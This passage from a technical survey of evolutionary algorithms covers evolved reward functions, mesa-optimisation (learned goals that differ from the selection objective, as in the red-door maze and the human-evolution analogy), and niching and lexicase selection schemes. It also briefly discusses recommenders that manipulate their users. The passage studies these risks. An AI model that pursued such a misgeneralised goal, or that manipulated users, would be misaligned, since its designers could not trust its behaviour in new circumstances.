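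The objection is strong against claims about how often real recommenders manipulate their users, but weaker against the claim that selection between learners can reveal an incentive, because the environment was the same with and without population-based training. The game provides the best support for the second claim because its rewards are simple enough to trace step by step. In the news model, a narrower mix of users can make clicks easier to predict, so even the comparison at equal accuracy does not fully separate better prediction from more predictable users.

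The news model also gave each recommender a separate user population, which affects whether selection favours changing the users. If several versions of a real recommender served the same people, a version that made them more predictable would help the other versions as much as itself, but if each version kept its own users for long enough, only the version that changed them would benefit. One could test whether the effect also occurs in a real service by running the same versions under both arrangements and measuring how much the users changed.

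## Goals that evolved agents pursue

Krueger and colleagues wrote the reward that each of their learners tried to maximise. That reward discouraged cooperation, but selection between the learners favoured it. A designer can also let the reward itself evolve. Each agent then inherits a way of rating outcomes and learns during its lifetime to bring about the ones it rates highly. Such an agent may pursue something that the fitness function does not measure.

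An evolutionary process can therefore increase something that its products do not pursue. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, explain the difference with a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in the bottle because a person searched through possible designs for one that worked, but the cap does not search for anything. The paper calls a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that do well on an objective represented inside it. Bloated programs resemble the bottle cap, because selection can favour length without any program pursuing it.

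### Inherited goals in a world without scores

In an early experiment, Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn when natural selection was their only feedback. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, describe the set-up. Agents moved around a grid containing food, predators and hiding places. Each agent had two neural networks:

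- The evaluation network rated the agent's current situation. Its weights stayed fixed from birth, so it worked as a set of inherited goals.
- The action network chose the agent's moves. After each move, the agent compared its new situation's rating with the previous one and adjusted this network to favour moves that led to better ratings.

The genome contained the evaluation network's weights and the action network's starting weights. There was no fitness function. An agent died if it ran out of energy or a predator caught it, and it could reproduce once it had stored enough energy.

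Ackley and Littman measured how long populations lasted before they died out. Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longest on average. Those that only learned lasted almost as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner.

Early in a run, the genes that made agents rate nearby food highly were similar across the population, while the genes for their initial response to it varied. Later the pattern reversed. Ackley and Littman interpreted this as a form of the Baldwin effect, in which a behaviour that ancestors had to learn gradually becomes innate. At first, agents needed the right goal to learn to approach food, but their descendants approached it from birth. Mitchell and Forrest caution that nobody had fully analysed the effect or measured its strength.

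If that interpretation is right, selection keeps an inherited goal accurate only while behaviour depends on it. Once agents approach food by instinct, mutations can alter how they rate food without much immediate harm. Some agents might then be born approaching food but rating it as bad, so learning would gradually undo a useful instinct.

### Rewards for things that fitness does not count

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) studied inherited goals under an explicit fitness function. It defined the best reward function for an agent as the one that leads to the highest average fitness across a set of environments. The agent learns only from its rewards and never observes its fitness.

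Their first environment was a 6×6 grid with walls, food in one corner, and water in another. The corners differed between environments but stayed the same throughout an agent's life. Eating removed an agent's hunger for one time step, and each step without hunger added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After drinking, an agent had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

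The agents used Q-learning and lived for 75,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a value to every combination of hunger and thirst. This was the best one:

| Agent's state | Fitness gained | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

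A hungry agent lost 0.04 more reward per step if it was also thirsty, although thirst did not directly affect fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone penalised thirst in this way. When the penalty was too large, agents drank enough but did not eat often enough.

The second environment had two boxes instead of food and water. A closed box contained food, but an agent had to open it and eat on the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000, so no agent could gain fitness in that time. Even so, the best of about 54,000 reward functions made opening a box less unpleasant for a hungry agent than doing anything else. Agents with this reward practised on empty boxes and began eating at nearly their full rate as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only for fitness first had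 to learn that opening boxes led to food.

Singh and colleagues found these rewards by testing every combination of coarsely spaced reward values rather than by evolving them, so their results show which rewards selection would favour but not whether evolution would find them. Early results from later experiments in the hungry-thirsty environment suggest that genetic programming can search for good rewards efficiently.

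A reward for avoiding thirst would spread by raising fitness, not despite lowering it, so it is not an implicit objective in the sense of the earlier tests. But it is still a goal that the fitness function does not contain. If the water became poisonous and every drink reduced fitness, the agent would still be rewarded for drinking.

### Why limited agents benefit

A Q-learning agent with unlimited experience would find the best behaviour for any reward, so a reward equal to fitness would be enough. A real agent has a limited life, so the right extra rewards help it by speeding up learning.

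One reason is that Q-learning passes information about rewards back slowly, one step at a time. Suppose the food is five moves from the water and only eating earns a reward. After its first meal, the agent has learned to eat when it is at the food. On the next direct trip it learns the value of the last move, on the following trip the value of the move before that, and so on. It learns that drinking is worthwhile on the seventh trip at the earliest. With a penalty for thirst, it learns this as soon as it drinks.

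Small penalties can also encourage exploration. The agents started with estimates close to zero for every action, so an action that led to a negative reward soon looked worse than an untried one. Singh and colleagues suggest that the simplest reward, positive for not being hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly because it lacked such penalties.

Agents that plan can also benefit from intermediate rewards. If an agent looks only three moves ahead and the food is five moves away, it expects the same fitness from every plan and has no reason to prefer one. A small reward for getting closer to food gives it a reason. An agent that could look ten moves ahead would not need this reward. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue more generally that a designer should choose an agent's internal rewards to serve the designer's goals, even if this means giving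 the agent different goals.

Hubinger and colleagues describe such stand-in goals as work done in advance. They imagine a child whose only aim is to spread its genes. To see why it should avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to work out that an injury slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child that dislikes pain would avoid the injury without working this out.

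A stand-in goal can also keep an agent from reaching its final goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent passes through a useful intermediate state to reach its final goal, then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Suppose the final goal is worth 100 and each attempt takes about 1,000 steps, so reaching it repeatedly earns about 0.1 per step. If the designer also gives 5 per step for being in the intermediate state, the agent earns about fifty times as much by staying there and never reaching the goal.

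### Goals that nobody wrote down

Singh and colleagues could read their agents' rewards from a table, but any goal in an evolved neural network would be somewhere in its weights, and neither the designer nor the fitness function would have specified it. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between the base objective, which a training process uses to choose between candidates, and the mesa-objective, which a candidate uses to choose between its own possible actions. In an evolutionary algorithm, the base objective is the fitness function. They argue that a candidate's mesa-objective can differ from the base objective.

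Their argument begins with the claim that a search may find candidates that themselves search. A simple model supports it. Suppose the outer search has *P* units of effort to spend in an environment with *N* different situations, each needing a different response. It can spend effort on tuning fixed responses, which it has to divide between the situations, or on building a candidate that works out responses for itself. If building in *x* units of search costs *f*(*x*), the effort available for each situation is

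**(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x***

For example, let *P* be 100 and let each unit of built-in search use up 10 of it. With five situations, tuning alone provides 20 units for each, while putting all of *P* into built-in search provides 10. With 50 situations, tuning provides only 2, but built-in search still provides 10. More varied environments should therefore favour candidates that plan.

This is the most speculative step. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable assumptions. A partial planning procedure may be useless, and they point out that a gradual search can find a planner only if the intermediate stages also score well.

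The next step is that selection acts on behaviour. If *F* is the fitness function, *G* is a candidate's internal goal and the candidate plans perfectly, then

behaviour of a candidate = whatever scores highest on *G*

candidate selected = the one whose behaviour scores highest on *F*

An agent's goal *G* affects selection only through the behaviour it produces. This is hard to dispute for an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, which scores a candidate's behaviour without examining the reasons for it.

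Different goals can also produce the same behaviour during training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns fitness by reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things will score equally well. If later mazes have blue doors and other red objects, the agent that seeks red things may skilfully navigate to the wrong object. In another of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. An agent that values button presses and one that values light will both press the button as often as they can, even if the fitness function counts only the light.

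The best reward in the hungry-thirsty environment contains a small example of the same problem. It gives 1.0 for being fed and thirsty, but thirsty agents cannot eat, so this state arises only when thirst returns just after a meal. A value of 0 would probably have produced much the same behaviour, so selection in the original environment favours neither value strongly. If thirsty agents became able to eat, an agent with the value of 1.0 would soon learn to stay at the food and ignore the water, which is also best for its fitness, while an agent with the value of 0 would keep walking to the water and miss meals.

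Hubinger and colleagues conclude that an evolved goal may differ from the fitness function, and that the difference may appear only in new circumstances. They also expect most planners that do well in training to have the wrong goal, because many more wrong goals than right ones fit the training environment. This second inference is weaker, because a search that strongly favoured certain goals could usually find the right one, however many wrong ones existed. Langdon and Poli make a similar argument about long programs, but they assume an unbiased search. Hubinger and colleagues think the bias probably favours wrong goals, because a stand-in such as food is often simpler to represent than the fitness function and needs less calculation.

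### The example of humans

Humans are the best-known example. Evolution selected them for passing on their genes, yet they use contraception. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents this as a famous example, along with our taste for sweet food, which helped our ancestors find scarce nutrition and now makes us overweight. *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* points to the sex drive, which is a drive for sex and not for offspring. Hubinger and colleagues also use the analogy as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that such a mismatch can happen, but they do not expect it "to live up to intense scrutiny".

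One objection is that "the goal of evolution" is ambiguous. *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* compares natural selection to a person breeding moths for a light colour. The breeder starts with 100 moths and breeds from all the light ones, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. The light version of the colour gene rises from 60% to 67.5% of all copies. We can calculate the light version's fitness from these figures, but the breeder was selecting for lightness, and fitness only measures how strong that selection was. In nature, the favoured trait also keeps changing. Dark moths did better in England's polluted cities, and light ones did better again when the air became cleaner.

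On this view, nobody should expect humans to pursue genetic fitness, because evolution selected for particular traits, including the desires to have sex, have children and look after them. Most people still have those desires. Contraception is also a poor example of a sudden change in behaviour, since people limited family size through infanticide and neglect long before it existed, and foragers had smaller families than farmers.

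Defenders of the analogy can accept most of this, because their argument depends only on drives whose consequences change with the environment, not on evolution having a single, constant target. Curiosity once led people to find out which plants were edible, and now it leads some to spend years on abstract mathematics, so the same drive may affect reproduction differently. The size of the change to expect is still disputed. The human example shows that behaviour can move away from what selection favoured, but it is weak evidence that a trained agent's behaviour will by default move catastrophically far.

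The ambiguity also matters less for evolutionary algorithms, because an explicit fitness function specifies one quantity and usually stays the same throughout a run. According to the essay about moths, a constant target should make an AI system more likely to pursue what its designers selected it for. This is plausible, but the hungry-thirsty experiment shows that a constant target is not enough, since the best reward still penalised thirst even though the fitness function never changed.

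Another objection is that genes shape a brain and its learning rules but do not specify a mind directly. The animal then learns most of what it knows, and little of that passes to its offspring through genes. Training an AI system instead adjusts the weights that produce its behaviour. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* argues against drawing conclusions about AI training from human evolution, and compares evolution with the learning that happens within an animal's lifetime. It mainly disputes the prediction that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead as human abilities did, but the difference in mechanism also matters for goals.

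One reply is that selection depends on the behaviour a genome produces after learning, so it still acts on the whole agent. How much the objection matters for an evolutionary algorithm depends on what the genotype contains. If evolution sets the rewards and leaves the rest to learning, the process resembles human evolution, whereas setting all the weights of a network that does no further learning is closer to ordinary training.

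Hubinger and colleagues also point out that early humans could not observe DNA, so a desire to spread it would have had to be innate, along with some understanding of how to do so. Goals involving food and pain are much easier to build because the senses detect both directly. An agent that can observe what its fitness function measures does not face this obstacle.

Evolution also provides far less feedback than training. In the hungry-thirsty environment, an agent could update its estimates 75,000 times for each fitness value that the outer search received. More feedback should help correct a goal that leads to mistakes during training, but it does not help when two goals lead to the same behaviour. A million more mazes with red doors would still not distinguish the goal of reaching doors from the goal of reaching red things, so the designer would need more varied mazes.

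### Looking for goals in evolved agents

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether an evolved agent has an internal goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Some recent work instead evolves rewards or lets them develop. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) simulates agents whose rewards arise and change as their surroundings change. *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses evolution to set how much weight an agent gives to exploration and to its task at each stage of training.

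In the closest experiment, reported in *Artificial Id*, Shkolnikov (2026) evolved controllers for a simulated bacterium. Each controller had an internal clock that ran twenty times more slowly near food. When a controller's time ran out, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen living controller took over its body. Controllers that stayed near food therefore lasted longer and had more chances to be copied, although they received no reward or score. Each condition had 2,048 parallel lineages and three repetitions.

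In one world, a weak built-in command already pushed the body roughly towards the food. Selection favoured a nearly constant backward push, which stopped the body from turning and let it settle just inside the feeding area. The evolved controller used no sensors and did worse than one Shkolnikov built by hand to steer with them. In a second world, the built-in command relied on out-of-date information, and the controllers evolved to use a sensor that detected the direction of the food. The share of time spent near food rose from 3% to 68–86%.

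Shkolnikov then swapped left and right in the food sensor. Controllers that could no longer evolve steered away from the food, while a population that was still evolving acquired a new response. The frozen controllers were following a cue whose meaning had changed. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition they had no goal, although their behaviour looks like the pursuit of an outdated one, because they could not compare plans. Each had only 20 parameters and simply turned sensor readings into movements. Shkolnikov does not claim that they represented a goal.

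An agent that goes to red objects instead of blue doors could likewise be following a reflex. A better test would also block the agent's usual routes. A reflex towards red would leave the agent pressing against the obstacle, whereas a planner should find a way round that it had never used in training. Even a successful detour would not prove that the agent plans, since evolution could have produced a general habit of following walls. Researchers would also need to look for a representation of the goal in the network, alter it, and see whether the agent then planned equally well to reach something else.

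## Spreading selection over niches and test cases

Selection can remove a half-formed planner before it becomes useful, and it can remove one of two equally good solutions. Designers who want to keep several kinds of candidate therefore change which candidates compete, or what they compete for. Each change creates its own selection pressure, which can push the population in directions the designer did not intend.

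### Losing one of two equal peaks

TwoMax is a test function with two equal peaks. A candidate is a string of *n* bits, and its score is the number of ones or the number of zeros, whichever is larger. The all-ones and all-zeros strings both score *n*, and strings with as many ones as zeros score lowest. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) surveys proofs about how a simple algorithm behaves on this function. At each step the algorithm picks a parent at random, regardless of score, and flips each bit with probability 1/*n*. The offspring replaces the worst candidate in the population unless the offspring scores lower.

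This is weak selection, yet the algorithm nearly always loses one of the two hills. *On Steady-State Evolutionary Algorithms and Selective Pressure* (Corus, Lissovoi and colleagues, 2021) proves that the chance of losing one approaches certainty as *n* grows, even if the population grows as fast as any fixed power of *n*. The loss happens early. Among 100 random strings of 100 bits, the best typically has about 63 or 64 bits of one kind. When strings are long, the best is usually well ahead of the second best. Because the algorithm always removes the worst candidate, whichever hill it is on, the best string's descendants fill the population before the others can catch up.

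A lost peak is very hard to recover. If every candidate is a string of 30 zeros, a single mutation has to flip all 30 bits to reach the other peak, which has a probability of about 1 in 2 × 10⁴⁴. The unintended tendency is for candidates to become similar. Neither peak has an advantage, so over many runs the population should end up at each about half the time.

Banning duplicate strings does not solve the problem, because near-copies of the leader can still take over. Banning duplicate scores also fails, because a new candidate then replaces any old one with the same score, even one on the other hill. Once a lineage has reached its peak, it can fill the lower score levels through common downhill mutations, while its rivals depend on much rarer uphill ones.

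Corus and colleagues show that weaker selection can be enough. An algorithm that always breeds from the worst candidate finds both peaks efficiently, provided that the population is somewhat larger than *n*. But if the worst candidate is stuck on a minor peak, it remains the only parent until it escapes. They therefore recommend drawing a few candidates at random and breeding from the worst of them. On standard satisfiability and knapsack problems, both rules found better solutions more often than choosing parents uniformly at random.

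### Competing only with a parent

In deterministic crowding, an offspring competes only with its own parent and replaces it if it scores at least as well. Without crossover, a population of *m* candidates becomes *m* separate hill climbers, each equally likely to end on either peak of TwoMax. The chance that they all end on the same peak is 2 × (½)*ᵐ*, which is 0.2% for a population of ten.

The number of candidates on each peak then depends on where the lineages started and not on how good the peaks are, so deterministic crowding favours peaks with wide bases. If 95% of random strings lie on the slopes of a poor peak, about 95% of the lineages will climb it and stay there. As Corus and colleagues point out, restarting a single climber would do equally well on TwoMax, so deterministic crowding also loses most of the benefit of having a population.

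In probabilistic crowding, a parent and its offspring each win with probability proportional to their score, so the worse one sometimes wins. If the parent scores 90 and the offspring 91, the offspring wins only 50.3% of the time, so there is almost no selection. According to *Runtime Analysis of Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (2022), probabilistic crowding has an exponentially small chance of finding both peaks efficiently, whatever the population size. Rescaling the scores to exaggerate such differences makes it as successful as deterministic crowding.

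### Dividing the score among neighbours

Fitness sharing keeps candidates in competition with the whole population but reduces the scores of those with close neighbours:

**shared score = score / sum of sh(*d*)**

sh(*d*) = 1 − (*d*/*s*)*ᵃ* if *d* is less than *s*, and 0 otherwise

Here *d* is the distance to another candidate, *s* is the radius of a niche, and *a* sets how quickly the penalty fades with distance. Most users set *a* to 1. The sum runs over the whole population, including the candidate itself, which contributes 1. Four identical candidates with no other neighbours therefore each get a quarter of their original score.

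Suppose 90 candidates sit on two peaks of height 10 and 5, and the peaks are further apart than *s*. If 60 are on the taller peak and 30 on the lower one, the shared scores are 10/60 and 5/30. Both equal 1/6, so neither group has an advantage. If the split were 70 to 20, the shared scores would be 1/7 and 1/4, and fitness-proportional selection would, on average, restore the 60 to 30 split in one generation.

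As a side effect, sharing rewards candidates for being isolated. Ten clones that each score 10 each have a shared score of 1, while a lone candidate that scores 2 keeps its full score and can expect twice as many offspring as any one clone. The designer's rule explicitly rewards isolation, so isolation is not an implicit objective in the strict sense. It is closer to misdescription, because the designer wanted candidates on separate peaks, but the rule rewards distance even where there is no peak.

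This pressure is useful on TwoMax. Sudholt describes how a population of three or more may first climb one hill together. As the population crowds towards the top, sharing drives the lowest-scoring candidate back down, through the middle and up the other hill. A population of two is too small for this, and both members end up on the same peak more than half the time.

Sharing can also discard the best solutions. In one of Sudholt's cases, two parents produce six offspring and the algorithm keeps the two candidates with the highest shared scores. With 30 bits and a radius of 15, suppose that both parents and four of the offspring are all zeros, while each of the other two offspring contains a single one. Measuring distance by the difference in the number of ones gives these shared scores:

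- All zeros: 30 / (6 + 2 × 14/15) = 3.814
- A single one: 29 / (2 + 6 × 14/15) = 3.816

The algorithm keeps the two near misses and deletes every copy of the optimum.

### What counts as close

Sudholt's results for sharing depend on measuring the distance between two strings by the difference in their number of ones. Counting the positions at which they differ hardly distinguishes the hills early in a run. Two random 100-bit strings with 60 ones each are on the same hill but differ in about 48 positions. A random string with 60 ones and another with 40 are on opposite hills and differ in about 52. The difference in the number of ones is 0 for the first pair and 20 for the second. Corus and colleagues cite experiments in which sharing based on differing positions failed on TwoMax.

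Choosing the radius also requires knowledge of the problem. If it is too small, candidates on the same peak do not share, and if it is too large, separate peaks count as one niche. Sudholt uses *n*/2, the smallest value that separates the two hills, but the designer seldom knows how far apart the peaks of a new problem are. Some recent methods estimate the radius from the population. *RDEx-MOP* (2026), for example, uses the average distance from a candidate to its third nearest neighbour to thin out a set of good compromises between several objectives. This radius shrinks as the candidates converge, so it measures crowding relative to the current set rather than the distance between peaks.

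Clearing is similar to sharing but harsher. The best candidate or few candidates in each niche keep their full scores, and the rest get zero. Those with zero score the same wherever they are, so they drift at random and can cross regions of low fitness that a hill climber would avoid. The table gives the proved results for TwoMax, where *m* is the population size.

| Rule | Population size in the proof | Result |
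|---|---|---|
| No protection | Grows no faster than a power of *n* | Almost always loses one hill |
| No duplicate strings | Grows more slowly than √*n* | Almost always misses one peak |
| No duplicate scores | No larger than a power of *n* | Almost always misses one peak |
| Deterministic crowding | No larger than a power of *n* | Finds both with probability at least 1 − 2^(1−*m*) |
| Sharing, by number of ones | At least 3 | Finds both |
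| Clearing, one winner per niche, radius *n*/2 | At least *n*²/4 | Finds both |

The three successful rules need on the order of *m* × *n* × log *n* evaluations. For clearing, a large population of 2,500 candidates for 100 bits is sufficient but may not be necessary. Clearing has the advantage of working with either measure of distance.

Protecting diversity slows search on easier problems. *Investigating the effects Diversity Mechanisms have on Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic Environments* (2016) compared six diversity mechanisms experimentally. Only clearing, crowding and sharing kept candidates near both peaks of TwoMax, but these three did worst on Counting Ones, which has a single peak.

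### Species

NEAT, which evolves the connections of neural networks as well as their weights, protects new designs in a similar way. A new connection often lowers a network's score until evolution has adjusted the weights around it. NEAT therefore groups networks into species, and each network competes mainly with others in its species. Two networks belong to the same species if the difference between their genotypes is below a compatibility threshold (*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, 2026).

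Each species receives offspring in proportion to the average score of its members, regardless of its size. If 80 networks average 6 and a new species of 20 averages 9, the next generation of 100 has 40 places for the old species and 60 for the new one. If the old species splits into two that each still average 6, together they get 12/21 of the places, or about 57 instead of 40. A lineage could therefore gain places by accumulating structural differences that have no effect on what its networks do. Designers can limit this by raising the threshold whenever the number of species exceeds a target.

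The measure of difference matters as much here as in fitness sharing. For instance, when the candidates are pieces of text, two of them can have nearly identical wording but contain opposite instructions, and a measure based on wording would put them in the same species.

### Protection without a distance measure

Implicit fitness sharing divides the reward for each test case equally among the candidates that pass it, so it doesn't require a measure of distance between candidates. If each case is worth 1 and eight candidates pass the same case, each candidate gets 1/8. The only candidate to pass a difficult case gets the full 1, more than it would get for passing seven cases that are each shared by eight candidates. This spreads the population across the tests, but it also rewards rare success of any kind. If a test has a wrong answer recorded as correct, a faulty program that is the only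 one to reproduce the mistake gets the full reward for that test.

Hutter and Legg, in *Fitness Uniform Optimization*, select parents using only the candidates' scores. They draw a random value between the lowest and highest scores in the population, then pick a candidate with the nearest score. Early in a run, most candidates score poorly and a few score well. If 90 candidates score 1, nine score 2 and one scores 3, each draw has a 25% chance of falling nearest to 3 and making the best candidate the parent. Choosing uniformly among candidates would pick it 1% of the time.

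This method favours candidates with rare scores, even when those scores are low. Late in a run, 98 candidates might score 10 while one scores 9 and another scores 1. The draw then selects the worst candidate 44% of the time, the one that scores 9 half of the time, and one of the 98 best only 6% of the time. Hutter and Legg accept this because they want one excellent candidate and do not need the whole population to converge. They also propose a version that deletes candidates with common scores and leaves the choice of parents to another rule.

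Hutter and Legg's measure treats two candidates with equal scores as identical, even if they are on different peaks of the same height. They consider this acceptable, but it is a serious limitation for a designer who wants both peaks of TwoMax. It resembles the ban on duplicate scores, which fails on that problem.

### Lexicase selection

A total score hides which test cases a candidate passes. Lexicase selection, which Lee Spector introduced in 2012, looks at the cases one at a time. To choose one parent, it does the following:

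1. Put every candidate in a pool and shuffle the test cases.
2. Take the next case and keep only the candidates with the lowest error on it.
3. Repeat until one candidate is left. If the cases run out first, choose at random among those remaining.

Here are the errors of three candidates on three cases.

| Candidate | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 0 | 18 |
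| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A is selected immediately if case 1 or case 2 comes first, and B is if case 3 comes first. A is therefore the parent two times in three and B one time in three. C, which has by far the lowest total, is never selected.

Lexicase selection thus favours specialists, candidates that are excellent on some cases but may be terrible on others. The composition of the test set also affects how often each candidate is selected. Cases 1 and 2 rank the candidates identically, and removing one would cut A's share from two thirds to a half. *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) counts such redundancy, along with population size, among the "hidden" parameters of a method that appears to have none.

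Epsilon-lexicase changes the outcome by keeping every candidate whose error is within a set distance, called the tolerance, of the best. With a tolerance of 1, C survives every case, while case 3 removes A and case 1 or 2 removes B, so C always wins. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports that the original version set the tolerance for each case to the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the candidates' errors from their own median. On every case in the table, the errors are 0, 1 and 9. Their median is 1 and their distances from it are 1, 0 and 8, so this rule would also set the tolerance to 1 and choose C. *Automating Parent Selection Configuration in Genetic Programming with Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the choice of tolerance can change performance substantially.

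Judged by total error, specialisation passes both tests for an implicit objective in this example. It spreads even though it increases total error, and it stops spreading once the designer relaxes the requirement for the best result on each case.

### Are the specialists useful?

Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2019), in *Lexicase Selection of Specialists*, argue that specialists are a main reason lexicase selection works. In an earlier run, they had seen 45 correct programs appear in a single generation, all with the same parent. That parent was in the worst quarter of its generation by total error, and the grandparent was nearly the worst of all.

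One experiment tested the idea by evolving populations of 1,000 programs to solve eight introductory programming exercises. Lexicase selection took 7.9% of its parents from the worse half of the population by total error, compared with 3.3% for tournaments of seven. Without ties, the figure for tournaments would be (½)⁷, or 0.8%, because all seven entrants would have to come from the worse half.

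Helmuth and colleagues then removed the candidates with the highest total error before each round of parent selection, keeping between 10% and 90% of the population. With lexicase selection, fewer runs succeeded as the filter became stricter, and this relationship was statistically significant on all eight problems. With tournament selection, it was not significant on any of them.

The experiment supports their explanation, but the filter also left fewer candidates to choose from. Removing the same number of candidates at random would show how much that mattered. Loss of diversity doesn't fully explain the result either. On an exercise in averaging a list of numbers, the filter made the population's behaviour more diverse, and lexicase selection still succeeded in fewer runs.

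A specialist also has to be chosen often enough for its lineage to survive. If a candidate is best on only one of 100 cases, it wins about 1% of selections. In a population of 512, it has a 0.6% chance of leaving no offspring in a generation, but in a population of 100 the chance is 37%. Hernandez, Lalejini and Ofria (*An Exploration of Exploration*, 2021) confirmed experimentally that the ratio of population size to test cases affects how widely lexicase selection explores. They also found that a tolerance can improve exploration.

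### Pareto selection and its end points

Pareto selection treats each test case or goal as a separate objective. NSGA-II, its most widely studied form, puts the candidates that no other candidate dominates into the first front, the non-dominated candidates among the rest into the second, and so on. When only part of a front fits into the next generation, it keeps the members with the largest crowding distance. To calculate this distance, the algorithm sorts the front on each objective, divides the gap between a candidate's two neighbours by the objective's range, and adds up the results across objectives. A candidate at either end of any objective has only one neighbour, and its crowding distance is infinite.

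In the lexicase example, no candidate dominates another, so A, B and C are all in the first front. C lies between A and B on every case, which gives it a crowding distance of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A and B are always at the ends, so NSGA-II keeps them and drops C if there is room for only two.

Pareto selection with crowding distance preserves extremes because it gives them infinite crowding distance, even when they are useless, such as the shortest program when length is an objective. *Optimal Distribution of Solutions for Crowding Distance on Linear Pareto Fronts* (2025) found that NSGA-II's final population often contains two identical candidates at each end of a two-objective front, because both copies have infinite crowding distance. In a population of 20, these duplicates would waste two places.

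Designers may still want the end points. *Speeding Up the NSGA-II via Dynamic Population Sizes* (2025) uses their infinite crowding distance to prove that the algorithm does not lose them on a standard test problem. SPEA2, a rival method, measures crowding by the distance to a near neighbour instead. *SPEA2+* (2026) proves that, with any constant population size, SPEA2 needs exponential expected time to find all the best compromises on a function with misleading slopes. SPEA2's measure does too little to keep the dominated candidates diverse.

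The need for niching can depend on the size of the problem. *Efficient Crystal Structure Prediction Using Universal Neural Network Potential with Diversity Preservation* (2025) found that niching kept an evolving population of crystal structures from collapsing onto a few compositions in searches with three or more chemical elements. Earlier work with two elements had found niching unnecessary.

### Comparing the designs

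Because real problems mix many difficulties, Hernandez, Lalejini and Ofria (2022), in *Diagnostic metrics for characterizing selection schemes*, built simple functions that isolate them. Each candidate was a list of 100 numbers between 0 and 100. They ran every scheme 50 times on each function, with 512 candidates, 50,000 generations and no crossover. The table covers three abilities:

- **Climbing** means raising all 100 numbers, both freely and in a fixed order.
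- **Keeping peaks** is the number of peaks, out of 100 equally high ones, that the final population occupied.
- **Crossing valleys** means climbing when each number has to pass through ever wider dips in score.

| Scheme | Climbing | Keeping peaks | Crossing valleys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation, best 8 | Solved in every run | 1 | Better than random |
| Tournaments of 8 | Solved in every run | 1 | Better than random |
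| Lexicase | Solved in every run, more slowly | Many | No better than random |
| Sharing, by genotype | Not solved | 1 | Best |
| Sharing, by phenotype | Not solved | A few | Best |
| Pareto ranking with sharing | Not solved | Most | Better than random |

Lexicase selection has trouble crossing fitness valleys because a candidate that gets worse on one case loses every selection in which that case comes early. Fitness sharing rewards the same step down if it moves the candidate to a less crowded area. On another function, with 100 paths of which only one led to the highest peak, lexicase selection was the only scheme that consistently scored well. Tournament selection converged on one path early and did well only when that path happened to be good.

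How well sharing works also depends on whether it compares genotypes or phenotypes. On the function with 100 peaks, only the largest number in a candidate's list counts towards its score. The other 99 can drift freely, so two candidates on the same peak may have such different genotypes that sharing barely lowers their scores. Comparing phenotypes avoids counting this drift as diversity. When the numbers had to rise in order, however, comparing genotypes worked better, possibly because drift in the unused numbers kept candidates from being penalised as similar.

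These rankings depend partly on the settings. Hernandez and colleagues used a sharing radius of only 0.3, although each number could range up to 100, and they found that larger radii kept more peaks. They also used an older Pareto method that lacks NSGA-II's elitism, which probably made it worse at climbing.

Rewarding difference throughout a run can greatly lower scores on an easy task. Frans, Soros and Witkowski (2021), in *Selecting for Selection*, evolved 16-bit strings whose score was twice the number of ones. Selection by score reached the maximum of 32, while selection by distance from the five nearest neighbours reached 15.8, about the same as the 16.1 reached by random selection. They also evolved neural networks to make the selections across three kinds of task. The best networks tended to favour unusual candidates early in a run and high scores later.

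### A simpler rival to lexicase

Designers can also spread selection over the test cases by down-sampling, which uses a different small subset of the cases in each generation, so different candidates win at different times. In *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025) compared epsilon-lexicase with tournaments of seven on three synthetic and four real formula-fitting problems. They ran each setting 30 times, with a population of 500 over 2,000 generations.

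With all the cases in use, lexicase did significantly better than tournaments on two of the synthetic problems. When each generation used only 10% of the cases, tournaments did as well as lexicase on those problems with a tenth of the evaluations, and they ran considerably faster. Down-sampling the cases in this way also made the tournament populations much more diverse and reduced bloat. On the synthetic problems, programs under ordinary tournaments grew up to four times as large as under ordinary lexicase, but with down-sampling they ended up smaller.

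Both methods did better with the full set of cases than with down-sampling on a small synthetic problem in which all five input variables mattered. The study covers only formula fitting on datasets of fewer than 250 rows, so it does not overturn Helmuth and colleagues' results on programming exercises. It also does not settle how lexicase compares with other methods. *Enhancing Generalization in Evolutionary Feature Construction for Symbolic Regression* (2026) found lexicase better than a Pareto tournament on 10 datasets and worse on two, though the Pareto tournament was much faster, partly because it bred from simpler programs.

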